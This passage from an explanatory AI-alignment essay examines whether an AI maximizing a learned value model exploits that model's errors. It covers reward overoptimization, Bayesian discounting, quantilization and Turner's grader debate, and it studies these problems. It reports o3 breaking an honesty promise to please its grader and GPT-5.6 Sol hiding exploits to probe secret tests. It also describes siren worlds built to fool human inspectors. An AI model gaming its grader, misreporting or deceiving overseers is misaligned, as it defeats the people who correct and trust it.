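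In the medical experiment, developers would have needed to improve the rubric by about step 240 to prevent the decline. The training score was still rising then, so they would have needed regular checks by a better judge to detect the problem. For a value model, that judge is usually people. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that an AI might exploit its evaluator faster than people can provide corrections. Developers can avoid this by pausing the search until people catch up, if they are willing to accept the delay and the AI hasn't already acted on a bad plan.

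### When the policy is more capable than its evaluator

Millidge conceded that a policy much more capable than its reward model might exploit it. The limited evidence on size doesn't clearly show this effect. Gao and colleagues optimized two chatbots, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against a reward model with only 12 million. Although the larger chatbot was 500 times the size of the reward model, true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both chatbots, and the gap between the reward model's score and true reward was nearly the same. The larger chatbot gained less from optimization, but only because it started out better. Results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters.

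This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both chatbots were also weak by current standards, and they came across the reward model's flaws through trial and error. Gao and colleagues say neither could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can. A policy that could work out how its evaluator judges plans might need only a few attempts to find an error that random sampling would almost never reach.

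The evaluator may also become more capable. Developers could build it from the same language model as the policy and give it more time to examine each plan than the policy spent producing it. Matching the policy's size isn't enough by itself, since Raychev and colleagues' story writer got worse even though its judge was equally large. In Go, more thinking time reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. No experiment described here paired an evaluator far better than people at judging plans with a policy far better than people at making them.

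Human corrections would be less dependable in that situation. In today's experiments, people can usually tell that a garbled string or a needless apology doesn't deserve a high score. A more capable policy might produce a city plan whose flaws nobody notices, or learn to mislead the people who check its work. The FAR.AI essay also raises this second possibility. If people approved such a plan and used it to retrain the value model, they would teach the model to repeat the error.

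## Whether an AI's uncertainty about values protects against its errors

Even if people can't reliably catch a value model's mistakes, the AI might. A capable AI would know that its value model could be wrong and that searching for the highest-scoring option tends to select one whose value is overestimated. It could then discount suspiciously high scores.

### Discounting high scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a way to correct the scores, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The AI needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for how good plans are before it sees any scores, and an estimate of how large the errors in the scores tend to be. It combines these with the scores using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and picks the plan with the highest corrected value.

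If true values and errors follow independent bell curves and the errors average zero, the corrected value is

m + a/(a + b) × (U − m)

where m is the average value of a plan, a is the variance of V, and b is the variance of the error. Noisier scores have a larger b, so the formula pulls them closer to the average.

Suppose that a million city plans are worth 50 on average, and that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 6. The highest score averages about 91. Since a/(a + b) is one half, the AI corrects 91 to about 71, which is what the winning plan is worth on average.

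The correction works because a plan's corrected value is its average true value given all the scores. The AI chooses using only the scores, which the corrected values already take into account, so choosing adds no bias. This holds for any number of plans and for distributions of any shape, provided that the prior and the estimate of the errors are right.

In this example, though, the correction makes the forecast more accurate without changing the AI's choice. It shrinks every score by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same and the city builds the same plan. That plan is still about 8 points worse than the best one available, which is worth 79 on average.

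*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also explains that the correction can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. In Yudkowsky's example of ten options, the highest-scoring option was usually a bad one with a very noisy estimate, and its score averaged 108. If the AI knows how noisy each estimate is and uses a bell-curve prior with the right average and spread, it corrects 108 to about −2.5 and the best good option's score from 12.3 to about 12.0, so it picks the good option. A bad option would need a score of nearly 770 to win, which practically never happens.

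### What the AI has to know about its errors

Muehlhauser called this solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). One commenter objected that the corrected values are also estimates and could have the same problem. The objection would be wrong if the AI's assumptions were correct, but it is fair if they aren't.

In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, how well uncertainty protects an AI depends on what it assumes about the errors. The highest-scoring of a million options was worth only about 0.4, compared with 4.9 for the best one. An AI that knew exactly how the errors were distributed would treat a score of 11 as a fluke, because a true value that high is practically impossible. It would instead pick an option with a score of about 4, which would be worth about 3.6 on average. But an AI that assumed bell-curve errors of the same size would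 shrink every score by less than 1 percent and still pick the option that scored 11. Tests on ordinary cases would provide little evidence against that assumption.

AI researcher Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that this difficulty is general. Bayesian methods usually have strong guarantees only if one of the AI's hypotheses is true, and the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses an AI could hold. Demski thinks calibration helps more. If an AI has often seen scores of 90 turn out to be worth 70, it can learn to correct them. But it can't learn to correct extreme scores that it has rarely or never seen. *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research program, similarly points out that the best actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have plenty of data, so the AI has to rely heavily on its prior there.

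Merely knowing that errors exist doesn't help at all, as AI researcher Stuart Armstrong showed. Suppose an AI knows that V may differ from U but has no idea how. For every way that V could differ, it considers the exact opposite equally likely. The possible errors cancel out, so the AI's best estimate of each plan's value is just its score:

average V = U + average (V − U) = U + 0

The AI therefore acts exactly as it would if it had no doubts.

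Armstrong gives the example of a nail factory whose AI counts straight pieces of metal (U), although its owners want nails (V). An AI that maximized U would produce a huge pile of metal with few nails in it. If U were wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, the true values would be 2U − V, or twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, and the pile would score very highly. Armstrong's later essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* discusses this symmetry again. Nobody would want 2U − V, but an AI has to know that before its uncertainty can give it any reason to hold back.

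People could tell the AI that maximizing U leads to a worse result than some default plan. Suppose the default plan scores 50 and the top plan scores 95. If the top plan is really worse, the model must overrate it by at least 45 points more than it overrates the default. This rules out many possible errors but not their opposites, so the errors no longer cancel. A more powerful search finds a higher-scoring plan, which widens the gap and rules out even more errors.

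Armstrong acknowledged that this isn't enough to discover V. It also may not help the AI much in choosing a plan. If the AI learns only that the top plan is bad, it can switch to the second-highest plan, which may be bad for an unrelated reason. The information may also be false. In the bell-curve example, the top plan was much better than an ordinary one, so an AI that believed it was bad would give up that gain.

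Knowing how values combine is more useful. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an AI that has a list of things that might be essential but doesn't know which ones are. Suppose the list has 20 features of a city, and exactly five are essential, meaning that losing any one of them would make the whole plan worthless. Each feature then has a one in four chance of being essential, so the AI will sacrifice one only if doing so raises the value of everything else by more than a third.

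This AI needs neither a special rule nor exact numbers to be cautious. If it thought only four of the features were essential, it would still demand a gain of a quarter. But the list doesn't protect an essential feature that isn't on it. Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the AI's model leaves out key variables.

### Why averaging over possible values may not protect the true ones

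An AI that is unsure which of several value functions is right can average them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Demski points out that the plan with the highest average need not be decent by all of them. Suppose the true values have a weight of 40 percent, and two mistaken alternatives have 30 percent each. A plan worth 0 by the true values and 100 by both alternatives averages 60, so it beats a plan worth 55 by all three.

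The true values are safe from being ignored entirely only if their weight w is more than one half. On a scale from 0 to 100, suppose that some plan is worth 100 by the true values. That plan averages at least 100w, and the AI's choice must average at least as much. Even if the chosen plan is worth 100 by every mistaken alternative, its true value must satisfy

V ≥ 100 × (2 − 1/w)

This guarantees 89 points if w is 90 percent, 33 if it is 60 percent, and nothing at 50 percent or below.

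Results should usually be better than this worst case. Demski notes that plausible value functions should overlap heavily, because the AI learned them all from the same evidence. It would be hard to find a city plan that is perfect by most reasonable accounts of human values and worthless by another. But a strong search looks through an enormous number of plans, and the value functions may give nearly the same scores to ordinary plans but different scores to the extreme ones it finds.

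### Learning which rewards to trust

An AI might instead treat its scores as evidence about V and learn from experience which ones to trust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a simple mathematical setting. An agent moves among states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. In a few states, the two differ. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

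The researchers compared an agent that maximizes observed reward with a Bayesian agent that maximizes its best estimate of true reward. They made the problem easy by assuming that at most a few states give false rewards, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half of the states have a true reward above 0.5. Both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. With 1,000 states, either can lose 0.999 per step compared with an agent that knows the true reward.

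The proof for the Bayesian agent, in the longer version of the paper, goes roughly like this:

1. The agent visits all the states, forms a favorite, and stays there.
2. Imagine another world with the same observed rewards, in which the favorite is really the worst state and the state with the lowest observed reward is really the best. Only two observed rewards are false.
3. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it stays in the worst state forever.

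The theorem holds for almost any prior, since it only requires the agent to end up with a favorite in some possible world. It doesn't contradict the earlier result about Bayesian correction, because if the agent's prior is right, unlucky worlds like this one are rare and the agent does as well as it expects on average. But in an unlucky world, treating rewards as evidence doesn't protect the agent, because nothing it observes reveals which rewards are false.

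The solution is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues proved that if at most q states can produce false reports, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it gets reports about each state from more than 2q states, or from at least one that is known to be reliable. In the first case, a majority vote is always right. In either case, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

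Everitt and colleagues think an AI could meet this condition by learning values from stories, since stories can describe any state and reach the agent almost anywhere. This supports the optimists, because language models already learn this way. But the theorem assumes most sources are right, so it offers no protection against a mistake that most people make or that similar value models share. Everitt and colleagues say systematic human misjudgments probably need different assumptions. An AI may also have few independent reports about the unfamiliar plans a strong search finds.

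When cross-checking isn't possible, the paper suggests picking at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, a method called quantilization. If 0.1 percent of states give false rewards and good states are as common as the theorem assumes, the average loss is at most about 0.06. The researchers tested this in a small simulated grid where good squares had a true reward of 0.9 and one bad square had a false reward of 1. A standard learning agent earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while agents that used quantilization earned between 0.67 and 0.77.

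Very good city plans may be much rarer than good squares on a grid. If most plans that score above the threshold are bad, as in the earlier example of a judge that was right about 99.9 percent of plans, one picked at random from them will usually be bad.

### When the AI becomes certain of the wrong thing

Suppose an AI does learn more and its uncertainty shrinks. Yudkowsky argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that this can remove a protection without removing the danger. He distinguishes three quantities:

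- **V** is what people truly value.
- **T** is the formal target, meaning whatever the AI's design defines as human values.
- **U** is the AI's current estimate of T.

The total error is then the sum of two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

As the AI learns, U approaches T and the first part shrinks. The second part is a mistake in the definition of T, so learning more about T can't correct it. The AI's uncertainty also covers only the first part, because the AI can be unsure what T is but has no reason to doubt that it should pursue T.

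Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose designers define human values in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is very unsure what that definition requires. It treats people's behavior as evidence and listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a human brain in complete detail and resolves its uncertainty. The definition favors giving people heroin, because that is what brains want most by the designers' criterion. People shout "stop!", but the AI learns nothing from this because it already knows everything about brains that its definition makes relevant.

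The definition was wrong from the start, but it did no harm while the AI was ignorant because the AI avoided drastic actions it was unsure about. Testing the AI at that stage would have shown that it was cautious and responsive, but would not have revealed what it would do later.

Defenders of value uncertainty reply that the target is at fault, not the uncertainty. If the AI initially gives the true values some probability and can use its evidence to distinguish them from the alternatives, its estimate will approach V. An AI that had learned V correctly could ignore some protests without doing harm, because it would know better than the protesters what they would endorse.

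This reply is correct, but the designers must ensure that the true values are among the possibilities the AI considers and that the evidence distinguishes them from the alternatives. Suppose that an AI learns only from residents' ratings of city plans. The ratings fit the hypothesis that people value whatever they would rate highly. The hypothesis that people value what they would endorse on reflection may fit the ratings almost as well. To tell the two apart, the AI needs cases in which people rated something highly and later regretted it. Language models' training data describes many such cases. Whether an AI treats the regret as a correction or as just another rating to predict depends on how its designers defined the target.

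Designers might try to keep the AI uncertain forever by choosing a target that it can never fully work out. Yudkowsky objects that if no evidence can resolve the uncertainty, people's protests can't affect it either, and the AI will again ignore them. That is true if the uncertainty is completely unresolvable, but if the AI can resolve part of it, the AI might keep learning from people's protests for a very long time without ever becoming certain.

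### Treating unfamiliar options as bad

A simpler rule is to mark down plans unlike the cases the value model learned from. The AI subtracts a safety margin from each plan's score, small for familiar plans and large for unfamiliar ones, and picks the plan with the highest result. Suppose an ordinary plan scores 80 with a margin of 3, and a radical plan scores 95 with a margin of 60. Their adjusted scores are 77 and 35, so the AI picks the ordinary plan.

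If no plan's error in either direction is larger than its margin, the rule's regret is at most twice the margin of the best plan. The proof follows the one for the 2e limit, with adjusted scores in place of the original ones. The chosen plan's own margin doesn't add to the regret, because the AI has already subtracted it. The model can be very wrong about every other plan, as long as the margins are large enough to cover the errors. This condition is much easier to satisfy than the earlier requirement that every error be small, and it doesn't require knowing the exact size of each error.

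The guarantee is weak when the best plan is unfamiliar. If the radical plan above were really worth 95, the city would lose about 15 points by rejecting it. A planner who followed this rule strictly would have rejected public sewers and vaccination when they were unfamiliar. Familiar options can also be bad, and a familiar policy may stop being safe when circumstances change.

Armstrong criticizes an extreme form of caution in which the AI judges each plan by its lowest score under any value function it considers possible. If a city already lacks something that is essential under one of these functions, the AI might sacrifice nearly everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it, because nothing else can raise the lowest score. Armstrong argues that any good reason for caution is better expressed as the probability and severity of a harm, which the AI can weigh against possible gains.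 That is right if the AI can estimate the probabilities. When it can't, as with errors in cases unlike any it has seen, a rough safety margin may be safer than a precise calculation based on a bad prior.

Yudkowsky also warns that an AI cautious enough to avoid every mistake might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch the caution off in situations that seem safe, and a strong search would find any flaw in their idea of what is safe.

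The rule's main weakness is that the AI has to recognize what is unfamiliar. A plan with an error larger than its margin can still win, and the search tends to select such plans because a large error and a small margin both raise the adjusted score. Suppose a value model badly overrates 1,000 of a million plans, and a detector flags 99 percent of those 1,000 as unfamiliar. About ten get through, and one of them may win. If the detector flags 99.99 percent, there is only about a 10 percent chance that any get through. But if the AI searches a billion plans of the same kind, about 100 will get past this better detector.

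Current models may not be good enough at estimating their own uncertainty, since GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings had almost no relation to its errors. GPT-4o-mini badly misjudged the reworded scenario about the elder's beard, and a margin based on how unusual a sentence looks would have been small for that scenario. Better measures of uncertainty may exist, and an AI could use several at once, but developers would have to test them on plans that a search had selected for high adjusted scores.

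Instead of permanently rejecting a radical plan that looks promising, a cautious AI could propose building one street of it first. The result would shrink the margin if the street worked well and lower the score if it didn't. However, a small trial can't reveal harms that take decades to appear.

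## Whether an AI with good values would maximize a value model at all

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that the AI carries out whichever plan its value model rates highest. In a series of essays in 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this assumption is the real mistake. Turner thinks people shouldn't try to build a value model that stays reliable under a hard search for highly rated plans, because an AI that cared about the right things wouldn't search that hard for whatever its own judgment rates highest.

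### Why Turner expects every grader to fail

Turner calls anything that rates plans a "grader". A value model is a grader, and so is a hypothetical procedure such as "rate this plan as Albert Einstein would after thinking about it for a while". The part of the AI that proposes plans is the "actor". Turner objects to designs in which the actor's main or only goal is to get high ratings from the grader.

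An actor like this has no reason to prefer a good plan to a bad plan with a better rating. Turner imagines a grader made up of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. (Diamonds stand in for any goal.) The vast number of possible plans would include some long sequence of actions that scrambles the thinking of anyone who studies it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number. A search of all possible plans would pick something like that.

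Turner's problem is different from the worry that an AI would tamper with its value model. A common remedy for tampering is to have the AI judge every possible future with its current value model, which would give a low score to a future where the model is broken. That doesn't help with Turner's problem, because a plan can get a mistakenly high score from a value model that nobody has tampered with.

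Turner was about 95 percent confident that people won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He argues that judging plans may be easier than producing them when the producer is trying to make a good plan, but not when the producer knows how the judge works and designs plans to get past it. He also thinks that if a superintelligent actor wanted only a high rating, grading plans for planting flowers would be as hopeless as grading plans for a good society. He therefore attributes the problem to building an actor that seeks high ratings from a grader, not to the complexity of human values. His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

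The percentages are Turner's own estimates, though the Go experiments give them some support. Turner accepts that safe graders exist in theory, since nothing can fool a grader that approves only a few plans on a fixed list. He limits his claim to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves. The proof checker Lean is an exception even for such plans, but Turner's claim is more plausible for graders that have to predict a plan's effects on the world.

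### Values that guide the search

Turner explains his alternative with a story about a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

At first both boys study. But evaluation-child chooses his plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, and her ratings are flawed. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher, and evaluation-child starts to spend less time on schoolwork. When he is much smarter, he discovers that writing certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could discover this too,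 but he would have no use for it, because writing the symbols isn't working hard.

In Turner's account, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. A fondness for candy might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view or planning to get some when hungry. Someone who lost a few of these habits would still like candy. Turner sketches how an AI that valued diamonds in this way might plan:

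1. It starts with the plan of doing nothing.
2. It thinks of a few changes to the plan, drawing on what it has learned.
3. It predicts the results of each change and adopts the first one that leads to more diamonds.
4. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, and then acts.
5. It decides what to think about in the same way. If it predicts that a line of thought would mislead it and so lead to fewer diamonds, it doesn't pursue that thought.

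The fifth step protects the AI. In Turner's story, value-child's friends are talking about a video game before math class. He predicts that if he keeps listening he will daydream through the lesson, so he walks away and asks a classmate about the homework. Turner expects a capable AI to manage its own thinking in a similar way. It would predict that searching all possible plans for the most impressive one would turn up a plan that fools it, so it wouldn't run that search.

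In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a search of a thousand options found a much better one than a search of a million. An AI that knew its errors had this distribution could do better by stopping at a thousand, even if it couldn't tell which scores were wrong.

Armstrong showed, though, that merely knowing its scores contain errors would give the AI no reason to stop. Turner's AI also has to realize that the plans at the top of a very long list are especially likely to be overrated. An AI that understood the optimizer's curse would probably realize this, which is much easier than knowing which plans are overrated.

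Turner accepts that value-child can make mistakes. For example, Turner agreed with a commenter that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would help him concentrate, and ask a friend to operate. One value can also lead someone to misjudge what serves another, as when someone who wants a gold laptop decides that buying it would help other people by stimulating the economy. But Turner claims that value-child makes such mistakes by accident and tries to avoid them, whereas evaluation-child looks for them.

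### Whose mistakes the AI would avoid

Steven Byrnes objected that the AI decides what counts as a corrupting input. Suppose an AI has learned an idea of diamonds that differs slightly from its programmer's, and it finds an easy way to make objects that fit only its own idea. The AI will see this as an excellent way to make diamonds, while the programmer will see it as exploiting a loophole. Byrnes argued that this is the same problem people have with graders, and that Turner's account hides it by leaving out the programmer.

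A participant in another discussion of Turner's ideas gave a human example. Someone who cares about saving lives might want to freeze people's heads so that future technology could upload their minds into a pleasant simulation. By the standard of natural selection, which gave people their concern for others, this is absurd, since uploaded people would have no genes. But by their own standards, the person hasn't been fooled and is applying their values to a new situation.

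Byrnes is right, but Yudkowsky's distinction between U, T and V shows how much of the problem remains. For Turner's AI, T is what it cares about, and U is its estimate of how much of that a plan will bring. The AI has a reason to avoid plans with a large U − T, because choosing them would be a mistake by its own standards, but this gives it no reason to avoid plans with a large T − V. Suppose the city's AI has learned to care about how often neighbors meet, while people value friendship. However careful it is about its own judgment, it might still give every building a single narrow staircase so that neighbors are always running into each other.

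After talking with Byrnes, Turner said that his own unclear writing had caused the apparent disagreement. He objects only to AIs for which a high rating is the main or only goal. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader harmlessly. An AI that uses a grader this way could still have standards that don't match people's.

### Whether direct values tolerate more error

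AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected more broadly that people will select a useful AI's plans very strongly for something, however the AI works inside, and that the results may be bad if that something is slightly wrong. An AI that wants high ratings may trick its grader, and an AI with values of its own may have the wrong ones. Shah thought Turner had described the first danger but assumed the second wouldn't arise. The mother might end up with an "almost-value-child" who loves a challenge, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones during training could teach an AI to want pictures.

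Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. One student may care a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, but both will probably do well at school. But if a grader badly overrates even one plan and the actor finds it, that error can ruin everything.

Charles Foster, who mostly sided with Turner, counted what developers would have to get right. To use a grader safely, they must make the AI care about its ratings and also build a grader that the AI can't fool. With direct values, they only have to make the AI care about the right thing. Shah agreed with the count but didn't think it settled the matter, for roughly this reason:

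1. To give an AI the right values, developers must judge its behavior accurately during training. Otherwise they will reward the wrong things.
2. If developers can judge the AI's plans accurately, they already have a grader that it can't fool.
3. Developers who can solve the problem for direct values can therefore solve it for graders too.

The second step is the weak one. Shah acknowledged that the argument was loose, and that an 80 percent solution might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader would need one better than 99 percent. There is good reason to expect such a difference, because during training developers have to judge only what the AI actually does, while it is still fairly weak. A grader has to be right about every plan the finished AI could propose, including plans designed to fool it. Turner's approach therefore does seem to require less accuracy.

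But it doesn't entirely avoid optimization against a grader. Turner doesn't object to using a grader in training, as long as the trained AI doesn't make high ratings its goal. Yet a flawed grader can distort an AI's values even if the AI never thinks about the grader, just as Gao and colleagues' chatbots came to exploit their reward models by trial and error. Turner hopes the AI will form good values early and then want to protect them, which would limit the damage from later errors.

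How much error is tolerable also depends on the kind of error. Turner's two students have the same values in slightly different proportions, and errors of that kind usually do little harm even when an AI does maximize. A missing value is much more dangerous, even if the AI is careful not to fool itself. Turner accepts the general point and expects that a superintelligent AI that valued paperclips but not people would kill everyone.

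Shah and Foster agreed on much by the end of their discussion. Foster conceded that direct values aren't obviously the better design but still found them more promising. Shah expected most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals anyway. If forced to choose, Shah would still have picked a grader, because people often don't know what they want. A grader can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them find out, whereas developers who instill values directly have to decide in advance which values to instill.

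If Turner is right, premise 3 can be false without leading to disaster. A search for the highest score would find a case in which the value model is badly wrong, but a well-made AI would never run that search. An AI might then safely have an imperfect value model as long as it didn't maximize it. Other researchers would still have the AI optimize for the value model's score, but less hard, as with quantilization.

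### Whether capable planners would maximize anyway

An AI that cares about diamonds still needs a way to tell which of two plans will produce more of them, and Turner's own sketch includes such a comparison. One commenter pointed out that nearly every agent does what its internal evaluation favors, but only some have a high evaluation as their goal, like a hedonist who thinks whatever thoughts feel best. Turner agreed with the distinction and objects only to agents whose goal is a high evaluation.

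However, an agent of the first kind can still search very hard. Shah pointed out that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because something must have selected them from all the possible plans. Small improvements also add up. Suppose a city plan has ten parts, each with four possible versions, and its score is the sum of its parts' scores. An AI that picks the best version of each part rates only 40 options but ends up with the highest-scoring of 4¹⁰ (about a million) plans. Turner's planner, which keeps making improvements until it runs out of them, could do something similar. It would be protected only if it noticed that its improvements were leading to plans it couldn't judge well.

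If becoming smarter means considering more options, the optimizer's curse might return as the AI improves itself. Turner answered that an AI that cared about diamonds would foresee this and avoid any upgrade that would leave it deceiving itself. Shah was less sure. If people could edit their own brains, Shah expected that several would carelessly destroy themselves, even though they wouldn't want to. An AI with good values might similarly misjudge how to preserve them.

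Competition could either encourage or discourage maximizing a value model. In the experiments on reward models, true reward usually rose at first as the search got stronger, so a developer with rivals has a reason to let its AI search further. But an AI that searches for plans it overrates wastes effort and makes bad decisions. A company whose AI keeps overestimating sales will lose money, so competition should discourage such errors. It does much less to correct mistakes about human values, because an AI that sees nothing wrong with a manipulative advertising campaign may help its owner beat its rivals.

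Some developers are building an internal evaluation into their agents. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes training a language model to predict what a plan will lead to and write down an estimate of its chance of success. The same network produces both the plan and the estimate. An agent that makes such estimates could search for plans that raise them, but it doesn't necessarily have that goal.

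Agents can also believe overestimates they didn't seek out. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated household, suggests that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes comes from restating what the agent already knows. According to the study, an agent that trusts its own optimistic predictions may attempt actions that aren't possible yet. This mistake resembles value-child's plan for brain surgery more than evaluation-child's symbols on the blackboard. The study recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model before acting. That works for finding out whether a cupboard is locked, but it is harder to check what people would value.

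### Whether training produces agents that want high ratings

Turner argued that nobody should design AIs whose goal is a high rating, and predicted that "we thankfully won't get them". His reason for the prediction was that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so an AI rewarded for collecting diamonds may come to want diamonds without ever thinking about the reward.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this prediction was too optimistic. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. None of these versions had received safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to know whether the model would side with its grader (the automated process that scores its work) or with the people it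 was supposed to serve. They proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leaders want the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

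The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumed users like it too.

In one task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the job finished |
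|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved much like evaluation-child. It mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even when it believed that its developers wanted the opposite. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding evaluations about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When two parties other than the grader were in conflict, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, teaching another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

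Some models have also looked for weaknesses in their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that reducing the influence of Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

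These results don't refute Turner's distinction, because the o3 experiment depends on it. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high reward without having a concept of reward. They also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and a model may aim for high grades in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The graders in these experiments were outside the model, so the experiments didn't test whether an AI looks for plans that exploit errors in its own judgment of what is good.

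The ultimate goals of such models are also unclear. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably try to satisfy the grader for its own sake. Such a model might behave well in training because good behavior satisfies the grader, then behave unpredictably where there is no clear grader. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3 was more cautious, concluding that "we can't tell what it is".

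*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when training would produce this behavior. In the model, an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about how it will be graded or by using skills specific to that task. Skills for one task may be of little use in another, but reasoning about grading is useful almost everywhere. If that reasoning gives some advantage on average, and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, it becomes more likely to dominate as the training tasks become more varied. This outcome isn't inevitable, since an AI could in principle memorize a good action for every situation it meets in training. The essay describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

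The essay adds that an AI that seeks reward may still behave well in an unfamiliar situation, for instance if it considers what a good grader would reward there. But that AI would be relying on its own model of good grading, and if it searched hard for whatever that model rated highest, the model's errors would matter as much as any other grader's.

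## Whether humans would endorse the highest-scoring states

An AI could always predict correctly what people would say about a plan and still choose one they wouldn't endorse, because what people say could be mistaken. Premise 4, that people would endorse the state the search returns, therefore depends on which human judgments the value model predicts and how good those judgments are.

### Three things a value model might predict

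Developers could train a value model to predict any of these:

- **First impressions:** how people would rate a state now, from a description.
- **Lived experience:** how people would rate it after living in it for some years.
- **Informed reflection:** how people would rate it once they understood it and had thought it over, with nobody manipulating them.

Only informed reflection matches the meaning of "endorse". Here is how the ratings might differ for three imaginary city plans:

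| Plan | First impressions | Lived experience | Informed reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large private houses, far apart | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Homes with entertainment so absorbing that residents rarely go out | 35 | 95 | 30 |
| Apartments around shared courtyards | 55 | 75 | 85 |

People like the idea of a large house but get tired of the driving that comes with it. Few people would choose the entertainment in advance, but after ten years of it, people want nothing else. The courtyards look cramped on paper, and people need time to see how they would benefit from them.

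The houses score highest under a perfect model of first impressions, the entertainment under a perfect model of lived experience, and the courtyards under a perfect model of informed reflection. Judged by informed reflection, the houses score 25 points below the courtyards and the entertainment scores 55 points below them. The models' predictions are correct in every case, so in Yudkowsky's terms, U matches T exactly and the whole error is in T − V.

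Most of the data on how people judge moral scenarios are first impressions, which are the easiest judgments to collect. Lived experience teaches people about a place, but it also changes how they rate the place. A search for high ratings from future residents will favor plans that make residents easy to please, and the heroin in Yudkowsky's example would get very high ratings. Nobody can collect the results of ideal reflection, so a model would have to infer them, for instance from cases in which people learned more and changed their minds.

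### Siren worlds

In 2014, Armstrong argued that a search of enough possible worlds could defeat even careful human inspectors. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Imagine an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to people. If people approve of a world, it becomes real.
2. People inspect each world using their values, statistics and every clever check they can think of. But a whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks, so the AI can design one that passes them all while hiding enormous suffering. Armstrong calls this a siren world.
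3. Now take away the evil AI. The siren world is still one of the possible worlds, so a search of all of them could find it, and people would approve of it.

Armstrong allows that truly good worlds may be more common than siren worlds, which must contain both suffering and a way to conceal it. He also worries about "marketing worlds", which are optimized entirely to impress inspectors, though without deliberate concealment. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a scale they both know. One has happy people whom it mostly leaves alone, while the other has humanlike puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. Armstrong expects the one with the puppets to win. Adding a statistical summary and an automated test wouldn't help, because the search would then find worlds that pass those too.

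A more accurate value model doesn't help if it predicts the inspectors' verdict. The inspectors would approve of the siren world, so a perfect model of their verdict scores it highly. Premise 3 holds because the model is accurate about this case, but premise 4 fails.

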